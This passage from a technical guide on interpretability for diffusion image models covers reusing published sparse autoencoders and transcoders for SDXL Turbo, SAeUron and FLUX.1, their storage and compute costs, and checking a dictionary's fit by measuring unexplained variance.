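Using a dictionary that someone else has already trained takes the fewest resources. Surkov and colleagues released their autoencoders for SDXL Turbo along with SDLens and SAEPaint. Cywiński and Deja published SAeUron's code and checkpoints, and Mazur and colleagues released their code and transcoders. An SDXL Turbo dictionary with 5,120 features takes about 50 MB at 32 bits, while the activations used to train it take almost 1 TB. A FLUX.1 transcoder takes 0.6 GB at 16 bits, so testing a single feature is feasible on a consumer card even if tracing 150 graphs is not.

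Xu and colleagues also offer an online demo of D-Scope. A demo can help readers find effects worth testing, but memorable examples are weak evidence because they don't show how often an edit fails.

A published dictionary also has to match the new study's model, layer and preprocessing. SAeUron's dictionaries, for example, were trained on activations from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on the benchmark's styles and objects, where they left 18% and 20% of the variance unexplained. Before using one on the original model, a researcher can record activations from a few hundred pictures and compute the unexplained variance there. If it is much higher, spending a few hours training a new dictionary is safer than interpreting features from one that fits the model poorly.
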